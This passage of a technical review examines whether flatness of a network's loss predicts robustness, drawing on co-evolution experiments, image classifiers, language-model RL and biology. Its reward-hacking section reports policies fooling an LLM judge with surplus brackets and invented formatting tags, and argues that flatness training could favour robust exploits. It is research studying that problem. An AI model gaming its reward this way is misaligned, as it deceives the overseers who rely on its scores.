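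On a scale from 0 to 1, the final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own generation and 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000. Performance against future opponents also improved. Predators up to generation 80,000 and prey up to generation 120,000 did significantly better against final-generation opponents than some of their ancestors did. Simione and Nolfi found no such progress when every agent trained against every opponent, with no validation set.

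In the robot experiments, each parent produced one mutant by replacing 2% of its weights with random values, and the mutant replaced its parent if it did at least as well. Unlike ES, this procedure doesn't reward a parent whose other possible mutants would have done well, so there is little reason to expect flat solutions. The robots still improved against unseen opponents.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) repeated the comparison using Salimans and colleagues' version of ES. All four methods used weight noise of 0.02 and the same total number of simulation steps, and differed mainly in how they chose training opponents. Each method produced ten champion predators and ten champion prey in separate runs. The table shows these champions' average scores against all 40 champions of the other species, almost all of which came from other runs.

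| Method | Training opponents | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random choice from past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | Random choice from an archive that removes weaker champions | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | Random choice from the past champions of ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Ten strong opponents, with a check against all 80 | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The choice of opponents doubled the predators' score against mostly unfamiliar prey, although the weight noise was the same. Training with ES was therefore not enough to produce a good generalist. The study did not measure robustness to weight perturbation, so the Generalist champions could have been more robust than the others, but the size of the noise would not explain any such difference.

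Even the best method left odd weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey, but one prey that moved back and forth made it spin harmlessly on the spot. This resembles the failures that Gleave and colleagues found, except that nobody had trained an adversary against this one fixed predator.

### The nearest thing to a joint measurement

No published study appears to have tested whether competitive agents that tolerate weight noise better also perform better against unseen opponents. The closest is a backgammon experiment from the 1990s.

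Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a network with about 4,000 weights by repeatedly mutating the current champion and having the mutant play against it. The first champion had all its weights at zero, and each mutation added Gaussian noise with a typical size of 0.05 per weight. In the initial version, a mutant that won more than half the games became the new champion. Play improved quickly and then declined to a mediocre level, because a few games of backgammon are too noisy to show which of two similar players is better. Pollack and Blair then made it harder for mutants to replace the champion.

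Nearby mutants won more often as the champion got better, although the opposite was expected, so parameter robustness seemed to increase with skill. The proposed explanation was that a small change to a good player's weights leaves most of its moves the same.

This may partly reflect weight size, the same problem as in the Humanoid experiment. The weights started at zero and had to grow, so fixed-size noise became smaller relative to them.

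The outside evidence is not encouraging for weight noise either. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, a benchmark program, and showed that Pollack and Blair's networks performed substantially worse. He had trained his networks with temporal-difference learning, which uses gradients to adjust predictions instead of mutating weights. He attributes the gap to the mutation method learning only a roughly linear approximation to good play. If so, the gap reflects a difference in skill and is not evidence that parameter robustness hurts. But it does show that selecting among noisy copies does not guarantee good results against an outside opponent.

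### Should we expect a correlation?

The best argument for a correlation comes from games in which opponents make physical contact. Rahn and colleagues found walking robots that collapsed after a tiny change in their policy parameters because their gait was already close to falling. Such a robot would probably also fall if an opponent bumped into it. In sumo or *You Shall Not Pass*, a stable gait could therefore protect against both parameter noise and rough opponents. Policies trained for flatness also kept more of their return when the robot's torso was heavier, which is somewhat similar to having an opponent lean on it.

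Robustness to parameter perturbation might also help against new opponents by making a policy less sensitive to its observations. Ma and Ying's inequality limits how much a network's output can change with its input if the output changes little with the first-layer weights. A policy that is less sensitive to its input should be harder to confuse with small changes in an opponent's posture. But the inequality applies only at observations where the weight sensitivity has been measured, and a new opponent can produce very different observations.

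The tokens in Simple Push illustrate how serious this gap can be. Each token has its own input, which is 1 when the opponent sends the token and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training opponents never send token 37. The weights attached to that input are then always multiplied by 0, so changing them has no effect on the return, and the landscape is flat in those directions. If a new opponent sends token 37, those arbitrary weights affect the policy's actions. Testing weight noise against the old opponents would not reveal the problem. Training for flatness wouldn't fix it either, because SAM would get no gradient for these weights and ES would only make them drift at random. Weight decay would help by shrinking them towards zero.

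Some weaknesses are also strategic and unrelated to instability, so a policy that tolerates noise better can be easier to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that gives rock a score of 10 and the other two moves a score of 0 before a softmax plays rock 99.99% of the time. Noise of 0.02 in the scores changes almost nothing, but an opponent that always plays paper beats this policy nearly every time. A policy that gives all three moves equal scores breaks even on average against every opponent, although the same noise shifts its move probabilities by about half a percentage point.

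Robustness to weight noise is therefore most likely to correlate with performance against new opponents when they play much like the training opponents or mainly jostle the agent. A correlation is least plausible when they exploit a weakness or counter a predictable strategy. Even in the most favourable cases, skill could explain part of the correlation, since a well-trained agent may both tolerate weight noise and beat more new opponents. The experiments so far support training against varied opponents much more strongly than relying on flatness.

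## Flatness and robustness in image classifiers and language models

Image classifiers offer a cleaner test of whether tolerance of weight changes goes with tolerance of input errors, because their mistakes don't affect later inputs. When a walking robot misreads a sensor, it takes a slightly wrong step and ends up in a state it would not otherwise have reached. If altered photos lower a classifier's accuracy, the cause is the network's sensitivity to its input, not its earlier mistakes. Researchers can also compare hundreds of classifiers, whereas the main study of SAM in control tasks used three robots. However, classifiers can't be used to study how a small error grows during an episode.

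### Clean training, altered photos

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, ran the experiment closest to Lee and Yoon's. They trained an 18-layer network on clean photos, with or without SAM, and then used an attack with ten gradient steps to alter the test photos and fool the network. The attack could change each colour value by at most one or two of its 255 brightness steps. For comparison, they also used adversarial training, which means training on photos altered by the same kind of attack. The table shows the percentage of test photos classified correctly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, averaged over three runs.

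| Training | Clean photos | Attack of 1 step | Attack of 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 78.0 | 19.6 | 3.0 |
| SAM, radius 0.2 | 78.5 | 23.1 | 4.2 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 78.7 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
| Adversarial, 1 step | 73.1 | 60.4 | 46.6 |

Robustness rose with every increase in SAM's radius, while clean accuracy barely changed. Greater skill is therefore less likely to explain the robustness here than in Lee and Yoon's experiments, where SAM also raised the undisturbed return. But the protection is weak, since a two-step attack still fooled the best SAM network on more than 90% of photos.

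Wei and colleagues suggest using SAM, which takes less computation, in place of adversarial training when a designer can't give up accuracy on clean photos. Their own results on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, weaken the case for this. A mild form of adversarial training, which limited the total length of the change to a photo, reached 94.5% on clean photos and 82.2% under the one-step attack. SAM with a radius of 0.4 reached 94.7% on clean photos and 56.1% under the attack. SAM's remaining advantage is that it needs one extra gradient computation per update, while their adversarial training needs ten.

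They did not measure sharpness, so the link to flatness is an inference from the training method. They also tested only one kind of attack, and a stronger one might shrink the gains. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the same effect when comparing SAM with standard optimizers such as Adam, and attributes it to SAM learning features that small perturbations cannot easily disturb.

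Wei and colleagues had given a similar explanation, using a linear classifier with one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature indicates the right class with probability p, and a small perturbation cannot flip it. Each weak feature leans towards the right class by only a small amount η, so an attacker can easily erode it. A robust classifier should therefore rely more on the strong feature. With the weak features' weights fixed at 1, ordinary training gives the strong one a weight of

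w* = ln(p / (1 − p)) / 2η.

Adversarial training with perturbations of size ε multiplies this weight by η/(η − ε). SAM with the same ε multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3, according to the paper. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the weight and SAM raises it by 0.17%. The SAM figure is too high because the derivation drops a factor. Restoring that factor gives 1 + ε²/(3d), which is almost exactly 1 when there are many weak features. The model predicts the correct direction of the effect, but the predicted effect is too small to explain why SAM doubled the accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100.

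### Perturbing the weights and the photos together

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) tested training on altered photos combined with weight perturbation. Adding weight perturbation would help little if flat weights already provided most of the available protection against input errors. The method alters each photo to raise the loss, shifts the weights to raise the loss on those altered photos, and then updates the network from those shifted weights. The shift in each layer is at most a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights.

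On CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to eight brightness steps, adversarial training alone peaked at 52.8% accuracy on attacked test photos and fell to 44.4% by the end of training. Adding weight perturbation raised the peak to 55.4% and the final accuracy to 54.7%. Most of the benefit came from preventing overfitting. Without weight perturbation, the network learned to withstand attacks on 84% of its training photos, but this robustness carried over poorly to new photos. Weight perturbation helped the network retain more of the robustness it had learned from altered photos when it was tested on new ones.

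The study also tested random weight noise, which is closer to what ES uses. Random noise had to be about as large as the weights (γ = 1) to flatten the loss as much as a worst-case perturbation with γ = 0.005. It hardly improved robustness at γ up to 0.3, and from 0.6 upwards it made robustness worse because the network could no longer learn properly. This fits the argument that random noise in many dimensions rarely points in the most damaging direction.

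A flatter loss also did not always mean greater robustness. Stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest loss of the five methods compared, but not the highest robustness, because the network had not learned enough by then. Raising γ to 0.02 gave the flattest loss of any setting but lower accuracy under attack.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured the relationship across a wide range of adversarially trained networks. They defined average-case flatness as

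E[ max L(w + ν, x + δ) ] − max L(w, x + δ),

where L is the loss, ν is random weight noise and the maxima are over small changes δ to the photo. In other words, they attacked the photos, added weight noise, attacked again and recorded how much the loss rose. The weight noise could be up to half the size of each layer's weights. This measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack. A worst-case version with much smaller weight changes had a correlation of only 0.54, partly because it was more sensitive to the chosen size.

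Worst-case perturbations were therefore more useful for training, while random perturbations were better for predicting robustness. These results are compatible because a network can become tolerant of random noise without being trained on it. For example, training with extra unlabelled photos produced the most robust network in the main comparison, which was also one of the flattest.

However, an engineer could not use this measurement as a shortcut, because it requires attacking the inputs, and anyone who can do that can measure robustness directly. For classifiers, the equivalent of the 2018 question is whether flatness of the loss on clean photos predicts robustness. Stutz and colleagues write that this flatness "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness". They also found no correlation between adversarial robustness and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which they could raise or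 lower fourfold by rescaling the weights.

### Do flatter classifiers cope better with new kinds of data?

An attack changes a photo imperceptibly. A policy may face much larger changes, such as fog on its camera or a room it has never seen. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether sharpness predicts how well networks handle changes on that scale. They scaled each perturbation to the size of the weight, which removes the main ambiguity from rescaling, and compared networks that other groups had already trained:

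- Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, sharpness did not identify the best ones. By one version of the measure, the flattest networks tended to make the most errors, both on ordinary photos and on sketches and other unusual images.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones consistently did worse on unusual images.
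- Among 50 versions of BERT, a language model, the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. On one set of unusual sentences, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, so there were large differences for sharpness to predict.

High learning rates gave CLIP flatter solutions but also overwrote more of the pre-trained knowledge that helped it with unusual images. The learning rate thus affected flatness and robustness separately, so the result does not mean that flatness does harm. Something similar could happen with policies, for instance if a training setting flattens the return and also makes the agent explore less.

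Andriushchenko and colleagues then trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on how the researchers normalised the outputs. For transformers, it was weak or negative even among networks trained with the same augmentation. The pattern was even less clear for photos with common corruptions such as noise and blur, which are the closest match to a noisy sensor.

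They used a simple network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to show why no single measure of sharpness can work for every dataset. Each coefficient in the sum is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A network with coefficients (2, 0, 0) therefore has lower average-case sharpness than one with (1, 1, 1), at 2 versus 3, but higher worst-case sharpness, at 2 versus 1. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when all of them matter about equally.

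These findings are compatible with the gains from SAM. Wei and colleagues changed the training method and made tiny changes to the inputs, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks that differed in many ways and mostly made large changes. Walter and colleagues' theory also distinguishes small changes from large ones, since adversarial examples further from the original input often lie in flat regions. For a classifier with two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to one class. The curvature is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Opazo's and Miyagawa's results from 2026 refine the link between flatness and robustness for small changes but do not extend it to large ones.

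The classifier evidence suggests that training a policy for flatness may help somewhat against small sensor errors, but that a flatness score is a poor way to choose among trained policies for a new setting.

### Faulty rewards in language models

Research on flatness in language models trained by reinforcement learning usually concerns errors in the reward. Designers can't score every reply by hand for helpfulness or correctness, so training uses a proxy, such as a reward model trained on human preferences, a fixed rule, or another language model acting as a judge. In reward hacking, the policy raises its proxy score by exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

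Ackermann and colleagues argue that flatness helps because the true reward should change gradually with the meaning of a reply. If two nearly identical replies get very different proxy scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. Let P be the probability that the policy produces a pair of replies within distance δ whose proxy scores differ by more than K, and suppose the true scores of such a pair differ by at most Lδ, with Lδ below K. The proxy's excess error in predicting preferences is then at least

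2(s(K) − s(Lδ))² · P,

where s is the logistic function. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, this comes to about 0.013. A policy that avoids steep places in the proxy avoids this particular source of error.

Their method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Like SAM, it computes a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters, and it reuses the replies that the unshifted model generated. The extra computation adds little to the total time here. In one set-up, the penalty raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating replies took 7.4 seconds.

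The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, however sharp, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee a flat region. The penalty can still discourage sharp peaks, because noisy updates keep overshooting them and landing on steep slopes. Ackermann and colleagues checked the connection between small gradients and flatness on a summarization task by perturbing a model's parameters in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in reward. As the gradient shrank during training, this drop also shrank, and the reward model's predictions became more accurate.

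The most direct test of reward hacking used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version of the reward checked answers by rule, and the other used a small language model to grade them. The grader was given the correct answer, but the policy could still learn to get wrong answers accepted. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from the original model. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

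| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger model ended up almost unable to solve the problems when a judge graded it and no penalty was used. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient penalty helped much more with the judge than with the rule, as expected if it works by avoiding the proxy's errors. They ran three seeds for the smaller model, and the gap between the two penalties was several times the variation between runs.

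They also trained models of three sizes to follow instructions, using a reward model trained on another model's preferences. The 3-billion-parameter model beat reference replies 44.2% of the time without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. The advantage was largest when the reward model was least accurate.

This is good evidence that the penalty reduces some kinds of reward hacking. It is less direct evidence about domain noise, because the error is present throughout training.

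### Keeping rare solutions alive

*Flat-RLVR* (October 2026), on which Lee and Yoon also worked, applies SAM to language models whose answers a program can check. It addresses the loss of variety that occurs when reinforcement learning makes a model's most common solutions more likely and almost eliminates rarer ones that are also correct, as it can do. The main measure is Pass@256, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. A problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of counting as solved, but if training cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the chance of counting as solved drops to 23%.

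Two small models were trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, with three seeds each, and tested on five benchmarks. SAM was added to three related training algorithms, GRPO, DAPO and CISPO. Each cell shows the average Pass@256 without SAM and then with it.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64.8 → 67.3 | 65.2 → 68.6 | 65.5 → 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.4 → 50.4 | 47.9 → 49.1 | 47.4 → 48.7 |

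Accuracy on a single attempt changed by at most 0.4 points. The confidence intervals overlap in most of these comparisons, but all six averages moved in the same direction. After GRPO, the Qwen model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems, compared with 2.8% with SAM. Random weight noise raised the training loss by 0.44 for the GRPO model and 0.06 for the SAM model, so SAM produced a flatter solution.

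Besides using SAM, the method adjusts the radius to the difficulty of the problem and centres the gradients, and it applies SAM only once every several updates. The study uses a reliable checker, so it doesn't test what happens when the reward is wrong. The study is relevant to changed tasks because a policy with several working solutions has alternatives if one stops working, but it didn't test this by making any of the solutions fail.

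In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025) gave less weight to words likely to cause very large gradients. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 0.42 to 0.63 for a model with 3 billion parameters, and average accuracy in question answering with tools rose from 13.8% to 27.3%. The gradient also became smoother during training, but this does not show whether the gains came from a flatter final model or only from limiting the influence of extreme updates.

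### Flattening an image generator in two spaces

Weight and input perturbation have also been combined in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim fine-tuned these models to score higher on a reward model that predicts human preferences. Ordinary fine-tuning often raised this score, but scores from other preference models and the quality of the images improved little or got worse.

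Their method shifts the generator's parameters, and then the generated image, in directions that lower the reward, and updates the generator using the gradient at the shifted point. They report that each shift helps on its own and that the two work best together. On one benchmark, a method called AlignProp raised the score it was training on from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered a second preference score from 20.55 to 20.21. With both shifts, the scores reached 32.0 and 21.5. In a study with 17 people, participants preferred the new method's images for visual quality in 57% to 65% of comparisons.

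The image is an input to the reward model but an action for the generator, so this experiment is closer to Lee and Yoon's tests of action noise than to a test with noisy sensors. The benefit of combining the two shifts suggests that parameter perturbations don't cover every harmful change to the action, which agrees with the theory. A parameter shift can change the image only in ways the generator can produce, while a direct shift can change any pixel.

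Kim and Sim also tracked how steeply the reward fell when they altered the images slightly. Across successive stages of fine-tuning, steeper falls went with lower scores from two other preference models (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). However, anything else that changed steadily during fine-tuning would also correlate with the scores.

### Exploits that are not fragile

All of this work on faulty rewards assumes that exploits tend to be sharp, but there is no general reason why an exploit should depend on more precise weights than a good solution does. People label something "reward hacking" because they know what they wanted, and nothing in the proxy reward separates an exploit from a good solution. Some exploits may well be sharp, such as an odd string of brackets that confuses a judge, since a slightly different string might not work.

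Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to any reply that ends with a confident summary, and 1 to a correct derivation. A small change in the weights won't stop a model from writing confident summaries, so this exploit still scores 0.9. If the same change ruins one derivation in five, and a ruined derivation scores 0, derivations average 0.8. Ordinary training would favour the derivation, but training for flatness would favour the exploit. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that watching the gradient could then be misleading, though they did not see this happen in their experiments.

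ES can also move towards a narrow exploit if the reward is high enough. If one perturbed copy in a thousand finds an exploit worth 100 points and the rest earn 1 point, the update moves mainly towards that copy, and later samples will find the exploit more often. Even so, when Qiu and colleagues rewarded language models for short answers, ES produced far fewer short but useless replies than reinforcement learning did. It is unclear whether flatness was responsible, because ES also changed the models' behaviour less overall. A more direct test would add the same weight noise to two models with equal proxy scores, one that exploits the reward and one that does not, and compare how much of its score each keeps.

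## The same question in biology: mutations and environments

Biologists have asked a version of this question since at least the 1940s. A mutation alters an organism's genes, much as a parameter perturbation alters a network's weights. A heat wave or a new food source changes the organism's surroundings but not its genes. Genetic robustness is the ability to keep functioning despite mutations, and environmental robustness is the ability to keep functioning when the surroundings change. According to *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (Lehner, 2010), Conrad Waddington expected the two to go together because he thought both kinds of change would act through the same molecular processes.

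It is harder to explain why organisms evolve to tolerate mutations than why they evolve to tolerate bad weather. A gene variant that protects against heat helps every carrier in every hot summer, but one that hides the effects of harmful mutations helps only the carriers that have such a mutation. If one newborn in a thousand has a new harmful mutation, the second variant can raise average reproductive success by only about 0.1%.

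Libiseller-Egger, Coltman and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness*, sort the proposed explanations for robustness to mutations into three groups. According to the congruence hypothesis, natural selection favours traits that help organisms cope with changing environments, and those traits happen to protect against mutations too. According to the direct-selection hypothesis, selection favours robustness to mutations for its own sake, which is most plausible where mutations are very frequent, as in RNA viruses. The intrinsic hypothesis attributes robustness to the structure of complex networks. For example, if most proteins interact with only a few others, losing a random one usually does little damage, whether or not selection favoured robustness. More than one explanation could be partly right.

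### Yeast, viruses and small RNAs

The largest study in favour of a link is Lehner's, which covers 4,656 yeast strains, each missing a different non-essential gene. Lehner counted the environments in which each strain grew poorly and the additional mutations that killed or weakened it. Strains sensitive to many environments also tended to be sensitive to many mutations, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Some of the environments contained drugs, which can block a protein and so act much like a gene deletion, but leaving these out lowered the correlation only to 0.34.

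These correlations look modest partly because the data are noisy. Two laboratories' screens for environmental sensitivity correlated at only 0.39, and two large genetic screens correlated at 0.41. Genetic screens correlated with environmental screens at 0.27 to 0.37, almost as strongly as two screens for the same kind of robustness.

However, every strain was a damaged version of the same yeast. A deletion that weakens a cell overall could make it more vulnerable to any further burden, whether a mutation or a salty medium. This parallels the skill problem in Lee and Yoon's experiments.

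Experiments on viruses come closer to testing the congruence hypothesis, because researchers can change the environment and let the virus evolve. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* (Butković, González and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Domingo-Calap, Pereira-Gómez and Sanjuán (2010). They exposed populations of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, to periodic bursts of heat until the populations evolved heat tolerance. The heat-tolerant viruses also withstood random mutations better than the control viruses. Because the researchers had selected only for heat tolerance, this is the result the congruence hypothesis predicts.

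Butković and colleagues compared two strains of turnip mosaic virus. One came from a calla lily and was poorly adapted to thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories. The other was its descendant after twelve rounds of evolution in thale cress. The researchers treated both strains with a chemical that causes mutations, infected 12 plants per group, and scored how quickly and widely symptoms appeared, on a scale from 0 to 12. In a separate test, they grew infected plants under four temperature regimes, two constant and two changing daily.

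| | Poorly adapted strain | Well-adapted strain |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the chemical | 1.17 | 7.33 |
| Score after the chemical | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Share of the score kept | 29% | 18% |
| Variance between temperature regimes | 0.76 | 1.31 |

The chemical significantly reduced the well-adapted strain's score but not the other's, and temperature also significantly affected only the well-adapted strain. Butković and colleagues conclude that the virus lost both kinds of robustness by specialising in one host and climate.

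The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the poorly adapted strain already scored very low when undisturbed. It kept 29% of its score and the well-adapted strain kept 18%, which is not a large difference with 12 plants per group. The temperature result may even reverse if we adjust for the starting level. The poorly adapted strain's variance of 0.76 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.87, or about 75% of its normal score, compared with about 16% for the well-adapted strain. Dividing by undisturbed performance matters here for the same reason as it does with policies.

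The mechanism behind a link is clearest in single molecules. In *Describing the structural robustness landscape of bacterial small RNAs*, Rodrigo and Fares (2012) simulated 79 short RNA molecules from the bacterium *E. coli*. An RNA strand's function depends on the shape it folds into, which depends on how strongly its building blocks attract one another. They measured genetic robustness by changing one building block at a time and calculating how much the fold changed. They imitated a changed environment by keeping the sequence fixed and randomly altering all the attraction energies in the model, typically by up to 20%.

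The two kinds of robustness were strongly correlated. MicF ranked first on both measures and C0064 ranked last. Rodrigo and Fares explain that the same energies hold the fold together in both cases, so a fold with more stabilizing energy than it needs survives either disturbance.

But the simulated environment is a set of parameters in the folding model, so the test is closer to comparing two kinds of parameter perturbation than to comparing weight noise with sensor noise. MicF's robustness is also uninteresting, because most of its bases are unpaired, which leaves little structure to disrupt.

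The study also found little evidence that selection made these molecules robust. Rodrigo and Fares compared them with artificial sequences that fold into the same shapes. When one method was used to generate those sequences, 32% of the natural molecules were significantly robust to mutations, but with the least biased method, only one of the 79 was. Much of the molecules' robustness may come from their shape, as the intrinsic hypothesis would suggest.

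### Where the link is weak or absent

*Effect of random and hub gene disruptions on environmental and mutational robustness* (Cooper, Morby and colleagues, 2006) reports a correlation in the opposite direction. The researchers disrupted one gene in each of twelve strains of *E. coli* and measured how fast the strains grew in 15 stressful environments. They also added 30 different second mutations to each strain, one at a time. Unlike Lehner, they divided each strain's growth rate under environmental stress by its growth rate in a comfortable environment, which removes much of the effect of general weakness.

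The strains that coped better with stressful environments tended to cope worse with mutations. The correlation was −0.41 and not significant, but it strengthened to −0.64 and became significant when Cooper and colleagues left out one unusually fragile strain. A dozen strains are too few to establish a negative relationship. The second mutations also did little harm on average in the rich growth medium, so the strains varied little in genetic robustness. Still, the experiment does not support a general link between robustness to mutations and robustness to environments.

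In *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome*, Proulx, Nuzhdin and Promislow (2007) measured how steady the activity of more than 5,000 yeast genes was across 35 environments, a large set of strains each with one gene deleted, and 30 wild strains from Californian vineyards. Genes with steady activity across environments also tended to have steady activity across the deletion strains and the wild strains, but the correlations were weak (0.26 and 0.13, respectively).

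The congruence hypothesis predicts these correlations, but Proulx and colleagues argue that it is not a complete explanation. If genetic robustness were only a by-product of environmental robustness, controlling for the environmental measure should eliminate the correlation between the two measures of genetic robustness. Doing so reduced the correlation only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.15.

This test is not decisive, because the environmental measure is imperfect, and controlling for it removes only part of the influence of whatever it measures. A single underlying trait, measured three times with noise, could produce all three correlations and still leave the remaining correlation of 0.15.

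Their other argument for direct selection is better. In theory, direct selection should favour genetic robustness most in genes that can buffer mutations in many others, meaning those whose proteins have many interaction partners. The number of partners correlated at about 0.10 with both measures of genetic robustness, but at only 0.04 with environmental robustness. This fits direct selection, although the number of partners explains only about 1% of the variation in genetic robustness. Proulx and colleagues call the support for both hypotheses mixed.

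They also found that genes under strong selection tended to have less steady activity across environments, the opposite of what they had predicted. Their explanation is that changing activity can be a useful response. A yeast cell in a hot medium should produce more of the proteins that protect it from heat. Similarly, a walking robot may need to shorten its stride on a slippery floor to keep its return from falling, so a policy can perform steadily without behaving steadily. The 2018 question is about performance, but this study measured something closer to behaviour.

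Libiseller-Egger and colleagues tested the congruence hypothesis on computer models of metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into cell material. They used 489 models: 53 of *E. coli* and its close relative *Shigella*, 406 of *Salmonella* and 30 of fungi. For each model, they calculated the probability that random mutations would disable a set of reactions without which the cell cannot grow, and compared it with the number of carbon sources, such as different sugars, on which the model could grow. If coping with many environments also makes a cell robust to mutations, the models that can grow on the most carbon sources should fail least often.

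They found no such correlation within any of the three groups. Most of the *E. coli* models had nearly the same failure probability, 2.87%, although the number of usable carbon sources ranged from 167 to 186. This probability depends almost entirely on how many reactions are individually essential. If each reaction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and about 290 are essential, the chance of losing at least one is about 2.9%.

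The reason is that an extra food source rarely provides a backup for anything else. Each one added about three reactions to a model, and these usually just carried the new food into the cell, where it joined the same central network as the other foods. Most of the essential reactions lay elsewhere, particularly in the production of amino acids. A policy could be similar if it accepted many kinds of sensor but passed all their readings through the same few fragile units.

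However, diet is a narrow measure of environmental robustness. The models leave out temperature, poisons and gene regulation, so this result doesn't contradict the experiment with heat-tolerant viruses. The result does show that an organism can become more versatile without becoming more tolerant of internal damage.

### Survival of the flattest

Lehman and colleagues cite a biological precedent for their 2018 argument, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (Wilke and colleagues, 2001). The experiment used "digital organisms", small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Wilke and colleagues evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors in identical environments, but gave one population in each pair a mutation rate four times as high. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation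 population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

They then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won when mutations were rare, but in every pair the slower program won when the mutation rate was high enough. The slower programs occupied lower but flatter peaks, so more of their mutated offspring still worked.

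Some invented numbers show why the winner changes. Suppose one program copies itself 1.5 times as fast as another, but 80% of mutations kill its offspring, compared with 40% for the slower program. With an average of U mutations per copy, the two produce working offspring at relative rates of

1.5·e^(−0.8U) and e^(−0.4U).

At U = 0.5 these are 1.00 and 0.82, so the faster program wins, but at U = 2 they are 0.30 and 0.45, so the slower one does. The switch happens at about U = 1. For the same reason, ES favors a plateau over a higher but narrower peak once its noise is large enough.

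In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) reran the competitions and confirmed the result under the original conditions. However, the mutation rate at which the winner changed depended on the starting conditions. The original competitions reused the same randomly assigned starting priorities for each pair. With new random priorities in every competition, that rate rose on average from about 1.4 mutations per copy to 2.0, and one pair showed no clear pattern. Real RNA viruses typically have about one mutation per copy or fewer, so Comas and colleagues doubted that these numbers apply to them. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) nevertheless demonstrated the effect in two populations of a real virus.

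These experiments are good evidence for direct selection when mutations are frequent. They also fit Lehman and colleagues' finding that ES favours flat regions. But Wilke and colleagues kept the environment the same for both populations in a pair and varied only the mutation rate. They did not test whether the flatter programs also cope better with a changed environment, so survival of the flattest provides no evidence on domain noise.

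### From organisms to policies

The congruence hypothesis predicts that selection for coping with varied environments also produces tolerance of mutations. The 2018 question about policies runs in the opposite direction, starting from tolerance of parameter noise. The closest parallel to congruence in reinforcement learning is the heavy-tail penalty that Jabs and colleagues tested, which targeted randomness in the task but usually also reduced sensitivity to parameter updates.

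If both kinds of robustness depend on the same mechanism, selection for either one could produce the other. The protein Hsp90 may be an example of such a mechanism. It helps other proteins fold correctly, and both heat and mutations can make proteins misfold. A cell with plenty of Hsp90 could therefore withstand both, whether its ancestors evolved in a hot climate or under a high mutation rate. Similarly, a walking robot's safety margin against falling could protect it from both parameter perturbations and domain noise.

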